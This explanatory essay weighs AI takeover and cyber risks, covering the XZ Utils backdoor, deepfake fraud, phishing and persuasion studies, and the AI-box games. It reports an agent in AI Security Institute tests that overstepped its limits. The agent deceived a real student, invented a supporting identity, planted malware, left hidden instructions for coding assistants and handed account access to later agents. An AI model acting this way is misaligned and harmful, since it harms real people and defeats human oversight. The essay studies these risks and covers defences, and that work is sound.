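In a speech launching the NCSC's annual review for 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", Professional Security reports. He said AI lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for far too long, at a scale and speed that used to be unimaginable. He did not think it had created new ways to attack. He blamed weak foundations in far too many organisations and their suppliers, and the review recommends proven defences.

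Horne's view doesn't quite contradict Amodei's. The hijacking of three million cameras and routers exploited an old weakness, and a bigger botnet of such devices would need no new kind of attack. But Horne, who thinks the usual defences are the right response, evidently doesn't expect the whole internet to be lost next year.

Official forecasts have also become outdated quickly. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, and that skilled people would need to stay involved. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them.

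The experts in the table were contacted by journalists or posted their opinions online, so their views can't show what most of the profession believes. The closest thing to a survey is an informal poll at a London conference in March 2025, which Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025) mentions. Jeremy Fleming, a former director of GCHQ, asked an audience of security professionals whether AI favoured attackers or defenders, and was surprised that they said attackers. He was broadly optimistic about defence. The poll was about a different question and took place before any of the events that worried Amodei.

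Martin told Computer Weekly that he broadly agreed with Fleming, though he thought it too early to tell who had the advantage. In his view, AI offers no "magic new tools" but makes disruption much easier. He had just published a paper on why attacks on computers had caused so much harm but no catastrophe. One reason he gave was that the most dangerous capabilities had stayed with a few powerful actors, who mostly showed some restraint. He thought AI put this in doubt. A misaligned swarm would be an extreme example of a capable attacker without restraint, so Martin shares some of Amodei's premises, though he rejects the scenario.

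### What "take over" means

Dhamani told Sabin that it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice, and much of the argument does depend on the definition. None of the experts defends the claim that AI agents could control every connected device, and the evidence is heavily against it. If "take over" means holding millions of poorly protected devices for months, criminals did that before AI agents were any good. Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars suggests something in between, such as enough control to disrupt banks, hospitals and shops in many countries at once and keep coming back.

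Madduluri and Nelson can therefore agree with the doubters about the literal claim and still be alarmed. Nelson argues that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. None of the objections about terabytes or supercomputers applies to that argument. Guerrero-Saade takes the recent hacks seriously, but he objects to the reasoning that an AI that can hack everything can control everything, and can therefore kill everyone. Each step needs its own argument, and the phrase "take over the internet" treats hacking and controlling as one step. An intruder who can crash a power company's computers doesn't necessarily know how to run a power station. Stuxnet's makers had to understand the equipment they were attacking as well as the computers that controlled it.

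Other parts of the dispute are about facts, so agreeing on a definition would not settle them. Tait disagrees with Zhou and Freeman less than he seems to, because he was talking about the most capable models and they were talking about small ones. The open question is how capable a model has to be to keep a botnet running, and whether a model that good will soon fit on cheap hardware. A fair test would put a small model on real devices with the usual passwords, rather than simulated ones, and have defenders try to remove it. Martin would have the explanation he asked for if the model kept spreading for a month, but if it died out in a few days, Anthropic would have to explain why larger numbers would make a difference.

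## Deceiving the people who control access

In most organisations, a few people have permission to do things on the computers that nobody else can. A program's maintainer can change its code, and a finance clerk can send the company's money. An attacker who deceives one of these people may not need a flaw in any machine. The practical way to "hack" a person is to make them believe something false just long enough to click a link, approve a change or make a payment, which is a different task from changing their opinions by argument.

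### Jia Tan and XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 software packages for the Linux systems Debian and Ubuntu used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In 2021 its lead maintainer was Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer. XZ Utils was also a valuable target because, on several versions of Linux, the program that lets administrators log in to a server remotely (SSH) loaded part of it. Anyone who controlled XZ Utils could therefore tamper with log-ins.

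On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the XZ project a small, harmless improvement. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the events that followed from public emails and code records. Tan kept sending useful work, and in April 2022 "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow to accept it. "Dennis Ens" joined in a month later. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that XZ was a hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the project. Many of the email addresses used in this campaign have never been found anywhere else, even in leaked databases, so the people behind them were probably invented to push Collin into sharing control.

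By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer". By 30 December, Tan could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Tan waited more than a year before adding a backdoor on 23 February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first contribution. The backdoor was hidden code that would have let its owner run commands on an affected server without logging in.

After the wait, Tan had permission to edit the program, prepared the finished packages that Linux distributors download, and received the reports from Google's automated testing of the program. Tan also had a good reputation. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight malicious changes in the project, and *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) puts Tan's contributions to several projects at over 500. When a testing tool began reporting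 errors in March, Tan successfully diverted attention by publishing a sham fix.

Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor because his test machines had become slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he describes remote log-ins that used too much processing power and odd errors from a memory-checking tool. Refused log-ins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, who stresses that he is not a security researcher, traced the delay to XZ Utils, told Debian privately on 28 March and warned the public the next day. The backdoor had been out for less than five weeks and had mostly reached pre-release systems.

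Nobody saw through Jia Tan, including Collin and the distributors. The attack failed because the backdoor used an extra half second of computing time, which exposed it. Since late January, developers had been discussing a change that would have stopped SSH from loading XZ Utils, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that this led Tan to attack sooner. If he is right, Maschmeyer's trilemma applied even to an attacker who had spent two years preparing, because the deadline left less time for testing. We can't tell how many similar campaigns exist, since a successful one would look like ordinary help.

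### An AI agent and a student

In late July 2026 an AI agent tried something similar in a day and a half. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had been running hacking exercises on its simulated networks, giving models internet access and switching off their usual cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single agent.

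That effort lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026). SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent had wrongly concluded that a real developer's software would lead it to its simulated target. It researched the people involved, invented an identity and hid malware in a change it offered to myNetwork, a network-scanning program.

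Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to help with, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, altered the code, and claimed to have left the suspicious part in by accident after private testing. Then a supposed engineer in Germany called Lena Brandt, posting from a second account, claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and urged the maintainer to accept it. The agent also emailed malicious files to the maintainer and another developer, and left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.

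The replies made Demir wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person, according to Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student*. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thinks several cases came close to causing it, because only human vigilance stopped the agent.

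The agent did badly partly because it asked for too much too soon. Jia Tan's supporters had made a reasonable request, that Collin accept help, and the malicious code came 20 months later. The agent was a stranger asking for approval of malicious code that a reader could already see. Demir could also test the code himself, so the number of accounts disagreeing with him hardly mattered.

AISI can't say how far the agent understood that these people were real. A mistake in the instructions led agents in some runs to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, though others misbehaved even when they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. So although the incident shows that a current model can invent a deception and keep it up under questioning, it gives little idea of how often one would. One agent left instructions for using its accounts, which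 later agents found and used. Keeping up a false identity for years would need this kind of hand-over, because a single run doesn't last that long.

AISI noticed the activity through general network monitoring and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but by then the agent had been arguing with Demir in public. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said after the summer's incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough.

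### The video call at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and several colleagues. All were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. The employee sent HK$200 million (about US$25 million) in 15 transfers to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

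Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the fakes in advance from existing recordings. The figures on the screen mostly gave orders and conversed very little, so the fraud did not require AI that could answer questions convincingly as a finance director. Arup said that its internal systems had not been compromised. The employee was authorized to make payments, so the fraudsters did not need to break in.

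The employee was right to suspect the message and to look for confirmation, but the fraudsters who sent it had also arranged the call that seemed to confirm it.

### Human and AI phishing compared

The best experiment on phishing is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). It covered 7,741 employees of a German university as part of their security training. For each employee with a public profile, a program searched the web for their email address, summarised up to five pages and wrote a personalised email. The program used modest open-weight models running on the team's own machines. For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to 100 randomly chosen people with public profiles, spending five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing the email. Other employees got a standard email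 written by either a person or a model.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked the link | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Standard, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Standard, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for personalised AI emails, because it divides by emails sent rather than delivered.)

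The expert was more than twice as successful as the AI. With only 99 emails, the expert's true success rate could be between about 17% and 34%, but even the low end is well above the AI's rate. Personalised AI emails did nearly three times as well as standard ones, though part of that gap may be because most of the standard emails went to people with no public profile. Among people who had one, standard emails succeeded between 3.3% and 7.6% of the time, depending on the group.

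The university had warned everyone to expect phishing at some point, which probably lowered all the rates. But it let the emails past its spam filter, which real criminals can't count on. A click is only the start of an intrusion, and the victim may still refuse to type in a password.

A smaller experiment found no gap between AI and human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent emails to 101 volunteers who expected targeted marketing. Human experts and AI each got 54% of people to click, AI with human help got 56%, and ordinary scam emails got 12%. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points. The models were stronger than those in the German study but dated from 2024. We can't tell from either experiment how a 2026 frontier model would compare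 with an expert.

Most criminals care more about cost than the click rate. Czybik and colleagues spent about $150 on their whole automated campaign, or 45 cents a click. Their expert worked for 11 hours and 40 minutes, or 29 minutes a click.

Suppose an attacker needs any one of a company's 50 employees to click, and each clicks independently with a probability of 10%. The chance that at least one does is

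1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995

With a standard email and a 4% click rate, the chance that at least one employee clicks is still 87%, though in practice one suspicious employee may warn the others. Against one particular person, such as the only administrator with a certain password, even the human expert's emails would fail about three times in four.

### What AI makes cheap

Tailoring a deception to one person used to require laborious research, which both phishing experiments automated. Heiding and colleagues' program produced an accurate profile of its target in 88% of cases. In the German study, however, the people with the most public information about them were about half as likely to click as the others, possibly because the models made poor use of long profiles.

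Attackers can now write fluently with almost no effort, so clumsy language is no longer a reliable warning sign. Fluency alone doesn't give them much of an advantage, since the standard AI email did no better than the human-written one.

Agreement among strangers on the internet is now very weak evidence, because an attacker can also easily invent supporters. The XZ campaign relied on several invented people complaining and agreeing with one another, and the agent in AISI's test created a supporter in the middle of an argument.

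The agent that argued with Demir didn't try to wait, but an AI could write useful code for a hundred projects at once while it waited for one maintainer to trust it. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a security researcher quoted by Reuters, thinks autonomous agents could dramatically increase the scale of such attempts. But running many campaigns at once wouldn't make any of them quick. Collin took 14 months to give Jia Tan direct access, and writing code faster would not have shortened that by much.

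### Defences that work on a convincing lie

AI can also help recognise phishing. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 381 emails, and it classified 97.25% correctly with no false alarms. But an attacker can keep rewriting an email until it gets past the detector, so some defences have to work even when the victim is deceived.

The simplest defense is to confirm a request by a second route. An employee who gets an unusual payment order hangs up and calls the supposed sender on a number from the company's own directory, not one given in the message or call. This works even against a perfect imitation, because the fraudster controls the original call but not the real person's phone. The check has to be routine, since fraudsters often claim that a transaction is secret or urgent, and a junior employee may not dare to doubt the boss.

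Passkeys protect log-ins in a similar way. A passkey replaces the password with a private key, usually kept on the user's phone or computer. At log-in, the device uses this key to sign a random number from the website. The device ties each key to one website's address, so it won't use the key on a lookalike site, even if the user is fooled. The user also has no password to read out to a caller. In April 2026 the NCSC recommended passkeys as the default for consumers. Passkeys would not have prevented the Arup fraud, where the employee was entitled to make payments, or stopped Jia Tan, whose access was genuine.

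For software, the equivalent is to check the code no matter who sent it. A project can require a second maintainer to approve every change, and distributors can build programs from the public source instead of trusting a finished package, as Arch Linux began doing for XZ Utils on the day Freund reported the backdoor. But a second reviewer is hard to find for a hobby project, and Jia Tan exploited Collin's lack of help.

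Organisations can also limit what one deceived person can give away. *AI Goes Phishing*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the German team work, advises them to assume that attackers will take over some accounts. Capita lacked such a limit because it did not separate everyday accounts from powerful ones. If payments above a set amount need a colleague's approval, a fraudster has to deceive two people.

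## Persuading a person by text: the AI-box games and controlled experiments

The victims of phishing and of the fake video call at Arup were wrong about who was contacting them. Someone who knows what the other side wants and has already decided to refuse should be harder to persuade. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, began testing whether conversation alone could persuade such a person.

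### The AI-box games

People kept telling Yudkowsky that a dangerous AI would be harmless in a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its makers, because the makers could always refuse to release it. Yudkowsky answered that a mind far beyond ours could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". They replied that they couldn't imagine any words that would make them let it out. No such AI existed, so he offered to play the part of one.

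In a private chat channel, one person plays the confined AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who has the power to let it out. They talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper holds out, the person playing the AI pays a small sum. Yudkowsky wrote down fuller rules after the first two games:

- The AI's player may lie, threaten and promise anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
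- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper may resist with logic, nonsense or flat refusal, and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up.
- The AI's player decides the result of any test within the story, so a gatekeeper who receives a cure for cancer can't announce that it killed the patients.
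- Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean did so in July for $20. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* adds that people then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let the AI out. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He has disclosed only that his method involved no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way".

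Later players have had mixed results too. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, after losing an earlier game as the AI. By the end of 2013 Tuxedage had three wins and three losses, apparently counting only games as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of losing. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game in which the gatekeeper's engineers checked nanobots the AI had designed, and the nanobots then ended up in the atmosphere. A real AI would have been free by then, but this didn't count as a win under Yudkowsky's rules.

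### What secret games can show

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that nobody could read a transcript and say they would have held out. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how hard a gatekeeper tried, or whether the reasons for giving in would have applied to a real AI. One of his readers, Hal Finney, suggested that gatekeepers first answer questions in public to show how firmly they had made up their minds. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

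The stakes were also tiny compared with those of guarding a real AI. Russell lost $10 by giving in, and he knew he was talking to Yudkowsky and endangering nobody. Both of Yudkowsky's losses came when more money was at stake. Somebody who claims to be the one high-stakes gatekeeper who gave in later wrote that they had tried to be indifferent to the money and mainly wanted to see his methods. They doubted that he could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Similarly, few prisoners talk their way out of prison, though they have years to talk to their guards and every reason to try.

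The gatekeepers were not typical people either. In 2002 Yudkowsky would play only against people who advocated boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. The three who played for high stakes seemed to him merely curious. Neither group much resembles the staff a sensible company would choose and train to guard a real AI. There is also no complete list of games, because players decide whether to report them. Even if Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers had been a random sample, his three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

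Another bias goes the opposite way. The AI's player was only a person, and couldn't use anything a superhuman mind might think of.

The games show that being unable to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists. Yudkowsky says that people who can't think of anything that would convince them just haven't found it yet. At least two people who were confident that nothing would persuade them changed their minds in one conversation. So this kind of persuasion is possible in a game, but we don't know how reliably it would work on a real guard.

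### Ten words and narrow channels

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, is confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not write ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. He is sceptical of AI danger in general, and called scenarios in which AI turns on mankind "just paranoid" in a comment reprinted on the economics website Econlib.

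Caplan's example is extreme in two ways, because the act is about the last thing most people would do and ten words is very little to work with. A forum writer who largely agrees with him tried in 2026 to sort out the cases in between, by ranking the powers of persuasion an AI might have:

1. Less than human: it is less convincing than a friend or a reasonably good salesman.
2. Ordinary human: it matches the best car salesman at the local dealership.
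3. Charismatic leader: it can get people to devote their lives to a cause they would not have chosen.
4. Hypnotic: it is much more powerful than any human persuader. It might work like a charismatic leader who speaks to each of millions of followers individually, or it might make people do things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands.
5. Complete control: it can make a person do anything the body is capable of.

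The writer would be surprised if an AI could be more persuasive than the leader with millions of personal conversations, and mainly argues that intelligence can't always make up for a narrow channel. The writer says a superhuman chess program with only half its pieces would lose to a mediocre player, and that an AI limited to 500 words has a similar handicap. To control someone completely, an AI would have to learn enough about their brain through conversation to predict it, but the brain may be as chaotic as the weather. Pictures and sounds might offer other ways to influence someone, by acting on perception. Ordinary persuasion also often involves offering something in exchange, such as a salary or a test drive, and a confined AI may have nothing to offer.

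The chess comparison shows that some handicaps are too big to overcome. Hardly anybody disputes this, since no single letter could talk a guard into anything, but people disagree about how much text is enough. Yudkowsky once described a harder version of his game, in which the gatekeeper has promised to type "AI DESTROYED" immediately and the AI gets one sentence in first. He hasn't played it, but gave himself a decent chance if the stakes were big enough and the gatekeeper believed in boxing. He would need that sentence only to make the gatekeeper curious enough to read a second one, whereas Caplan's ten words have to persuade on their own.

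Another reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares also make, is that an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people instead of arguing with them. This is a good answer to people who think an AI could only debate, but it means the AI's power comes partly from money and other people's secrets, which its makers can try to keep away from it.

*Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the limits on persuasion but argues that they don't matter much. Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler each gained control of a country without hypnosis. An AI only as persuasive as they were could back many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could wait for an opportunity too. The post also suggests that the head of an AI company would be an easier target than a whole nation, because that person already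 wants to believe that the company's model is good.

The friend whose view prompted the post had argued that there is something like an efficient market for power, because people, unlike hacked computers, notice when someone is gaining influence and push back. According to the post, this resistance has often failed in times of crisis, and although most people who seek power fail, an AI could overcome that by backing enough of them. But the famous cases are the few that succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how many attempts an AI would need or whether its opponents would notice the earlier ones.

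### What makes a model persuasive

Researchers can't test a superhuman mind in an experiment, but they can count the people who weren't persuaded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the team compared them with people whom no model had tried to persuade. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

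Talking worked better than a written appeal. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The team then varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Average gain, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Training the model with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
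| Picking the best of at least 12 possible replies each time (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the individual | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages to the listener helped least, though it was the technique many people had feared most. Deep canvassing and appeals to the listener's own moral values, two techniques that human campaigners use, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

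Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change the person's mind most, and used it to pick the replies. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a laptop, so someone who wants a persuasive model doesn't need a big company's permission.

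The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims, and they were less accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were more true than false. But when the team told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one of the experiments.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the team told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that tries to state as many facts as possible apparently also makes more mistakes.

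### Debate champions and professional canvassers

If persuasion depends on producing a lot of information quickly, a model should beat even very good human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers, from Oxford, two other universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, first published the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

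In the first three experiments, people rated one of ten British policy proposals, chatted with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The team recruited three groups of strong human opponents. It ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth. It also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The third group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations each. The best persuader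 in each group won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasion effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. (The lead over the coached debaters comes from a slightly different comparison, in which the lead before coaching was 6.0 points.) The team also estimated each person's effect separately across the first two experiments. The best individual, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, which was below the AI's average.

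For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect on listeners rose by 1.0 point, which is small enough to be due to chance.

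### When people drew level

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore slowed some of the AIs to the debaters' pace and had them write equally short messages. These AIs lost their advantage over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

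By a rough estimate (average message length times average number of exchanges), the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, the slowed AI about 350 and the coached debaters about 280. This comparison is the closest thing we have to a test of the narrow-channel argument, and it partly supports it. With a few hundred words and time to think, the models tested in late 2025 were about as persuasive as a trained debater. A much better model might be more persuasive with the same number of words.

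The team thinks the number of checkable claims again explains the result. That number fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 when they slowed the AI, and it accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. The team reports that the coached debaters' claims rose by 54%, or 1.6 claims, which means they made between four and five per conversation.

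The listeners' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong. False claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

The chat software may also have put the human persuaders at a disadvantage, because they couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner could paste prepared answers. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and people may listen more to a friend or their own doctor than to an AI or a debater.

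### Real money

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The comparison group again talked about something else.

The canvassers raised the average donation per person by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference between them is more certain, with a range of 11.3p to 18.1p.

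These were small sums that the participants had only just received, and canvassers may not be at their best in text chat. Giving away 21p of a £1 bonus is much easier than setting up a monthly donation, let alone releasing a dangerous AI.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called the study's results "definitive". His company, Anthropic, made the model that most consistently performed well. He has good grounds for the claim when it comes to short text conversations with strangers, because the team registered its plans before each experiment and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. But the conversations are private apart from 24 examples, so outsiders can't check what the AI said in the rest.

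### What 13 points means for 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people are spread evenly over the scale from 0 to 100, so that there are ten at each point and 500 on each side of the middle. An AI then talks to all of them, and each moves up by 13 points. Everyone who started between 37 and 50 crosses the middle:

13 × 10 = 130 people

The proposal now has 630 supporters instead of 500. Elite debaters, with 8.3 points, would have won over 83 people.

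People move by different amounts. The average would also be 13 if 260 out of 1,000 people moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move. And if most people have strong opinions, few are close enough to the middle to cross it. In the actual experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders. Some might have changed their answer anyway, so the difference between the AI and the human persuaders is more informative than the 48%.

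Most of the effect also wears off. In September 2026 the team again asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments for their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the example, about 19 of the AI's 130 converts would remain, and about 4 of the human persuaders' converts. When the team offered participants in the donation experiment another £1 after four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

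The 2025 study had found that the effects lasted longer, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's influence remaining after one month. The two results are compatible if opinions keep moving back toward where they started, but the studies used different models and issues.

### People who agreed to listen

All these participants had volunteered for a paid study, at about £12 an hour in the 2026 experiments. They expected a conversation and mostly stayed for it, whereas someone who gets an unsolicited political message can delete it. If only 50 of the 1,000 people in the example had talked to the AI for long enough, it would have won over six or seven people instead of 130.

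Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and add that, for influence over a whole population, how many people see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is. Before the 2026 study, the 2025 paper warned that long, fact-filled conversations may be hardest to achieve outside a survey.

The objection casts much more doubt on the size of the effect than on the comparison between the AI and human debaters. Both talked to the same kind of volunteers, and the AI clearly beat the debaters in 45 of the 49 subgroups the team examined. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but the typical conversation lasted six. They also weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since an effect of that kind would be unlikely to show up in a survey ten months later.

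Another worry is that listeners in a survey lose nothing by agreeing. Schoenegger and colleagues addressed this in an earlier experiment, described in Import AI. They paid participants for correct quiz answers and paid human persuaders for steering participants towards a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. The language model still persuaded people more often than the paid humans did. But few people care about a trivia answer as much as they care about their politics, or as much as a guard should care about a dangerous AI.

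Hundreds of millions of people also choose to talk to chatbots every week, so those chatbots don't have to win their attention first. Nobody has yet measured whether the effects of many such conversations add up or fade each time. Long conversations have seriously harmed some users.

The objection may apply least to the staff of an AI company. They read what their models write for hours a day because their job requires it, much as the rules required Yudkowsky's gatekeepers to read what the AI player wrote. But they can limit how much a model writes. In the experiments, limiting the AI's speed and length was enough to make it no more persuasive than a good debater. A company can also require several people to agree before anyone gives a model more access. Yudkowsky suggested this variant of his game in 2002 but said he had no time to play it.

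## Images and sounds that act on perception

The AI models and canvassers in the persuasion experiments had to give people reasons, even if some were bad. A picture or sound that acted directly on the brain would need no reasons, so people couldn't protect themselves by deciding in advance to refuse. In an extreme fictional case, David Langford's short story "BLIT" (1988), certain pictures kill anyone who sees them. A terrorist stencils one on walls at night, wearing goggles that distort his view of it. The premise is that the brain is like a computer that the wrong input can crash. Something slightly like that happened in Japan in 1997.

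### The Pokémon broadcast

On 16 December 1997, about 4.6 million Japanese households watched an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which an explosion filled the screen with red and blue flashes. The colours alternated with every frame for several seconds, so each appeared 12 times a second. Ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital, most of them schoolchildren.

Flashing lights, certain patterns and changes of colour can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* explains that these people have hyperexcitable brains, and that a seizure starts when flashes stimulate enough neurons in the visual cortex, which processes sight. The condition is most common between the ages of 8 and 25. People may not know they have it if they have never seen anything that triggers it. In *Photic- and pattern-induced seizures*, Fisher, Harding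 and colleagues (2005) report that only 24% of those who had a seizure during a Pokémon cartoon broadcast in Japan in 1997 had ever had one before.

The same review estimates that light triggers seizures in about 1 in 10,000 people, and in about 1 in 4,000 of those aged 5 to 24. If each household had one young viewer, about 1,150 susceptible people were watching, so 685 hospital cases is roughly the expected number. But some 12,000 other children reported milder symptoms, far too many for sensitivity to light to explain. Live Science's *Cartoon Seizures* argues that the scare was largely mass hysteria, because headaches, dizziness and vomiting are more typical of mass hysteria than of seizures. That plausibly explains the milder cases, though it is unlikely to account for all the hospital cases.

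The flashes did so much harm because millions of people were watching. They would nearly always fail against one randomly chosen guard. An attacker who knows that the target has epilepsy has a better chance. In December 2016 somebody sent a flashing animation over Twitter to Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist who had written about his epilepsy, and he had a seizure.

Even a successful attack of this kind gives the attacker no control over what the victim does. *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) lists symptoms that range from jerking eyelids and brief lapses of awareness to full convulsions. The symptoms depend on the victim's brain, and nobody knows how to put an instruction into the flashes, such as one that makes a guard open a door. The OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found similarly let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over.

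Sounds can also trigger seizures, but in most populations visual triggers are the most common. The 2022 review mentions one patient who had seizures in reaction to loud noises.

Dangerous flashes are easy to screen out. After 1997, broadcasters adopted limits on flashes that come more than three times a second or fill more than a quarter of the screen. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that seizures blamed on television then became less common in Japan. *Visually-provoked seizures* (Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice to makers of games, web videos and virtual reality, and notes that software or trained inspectors can find the dangerous patterns.

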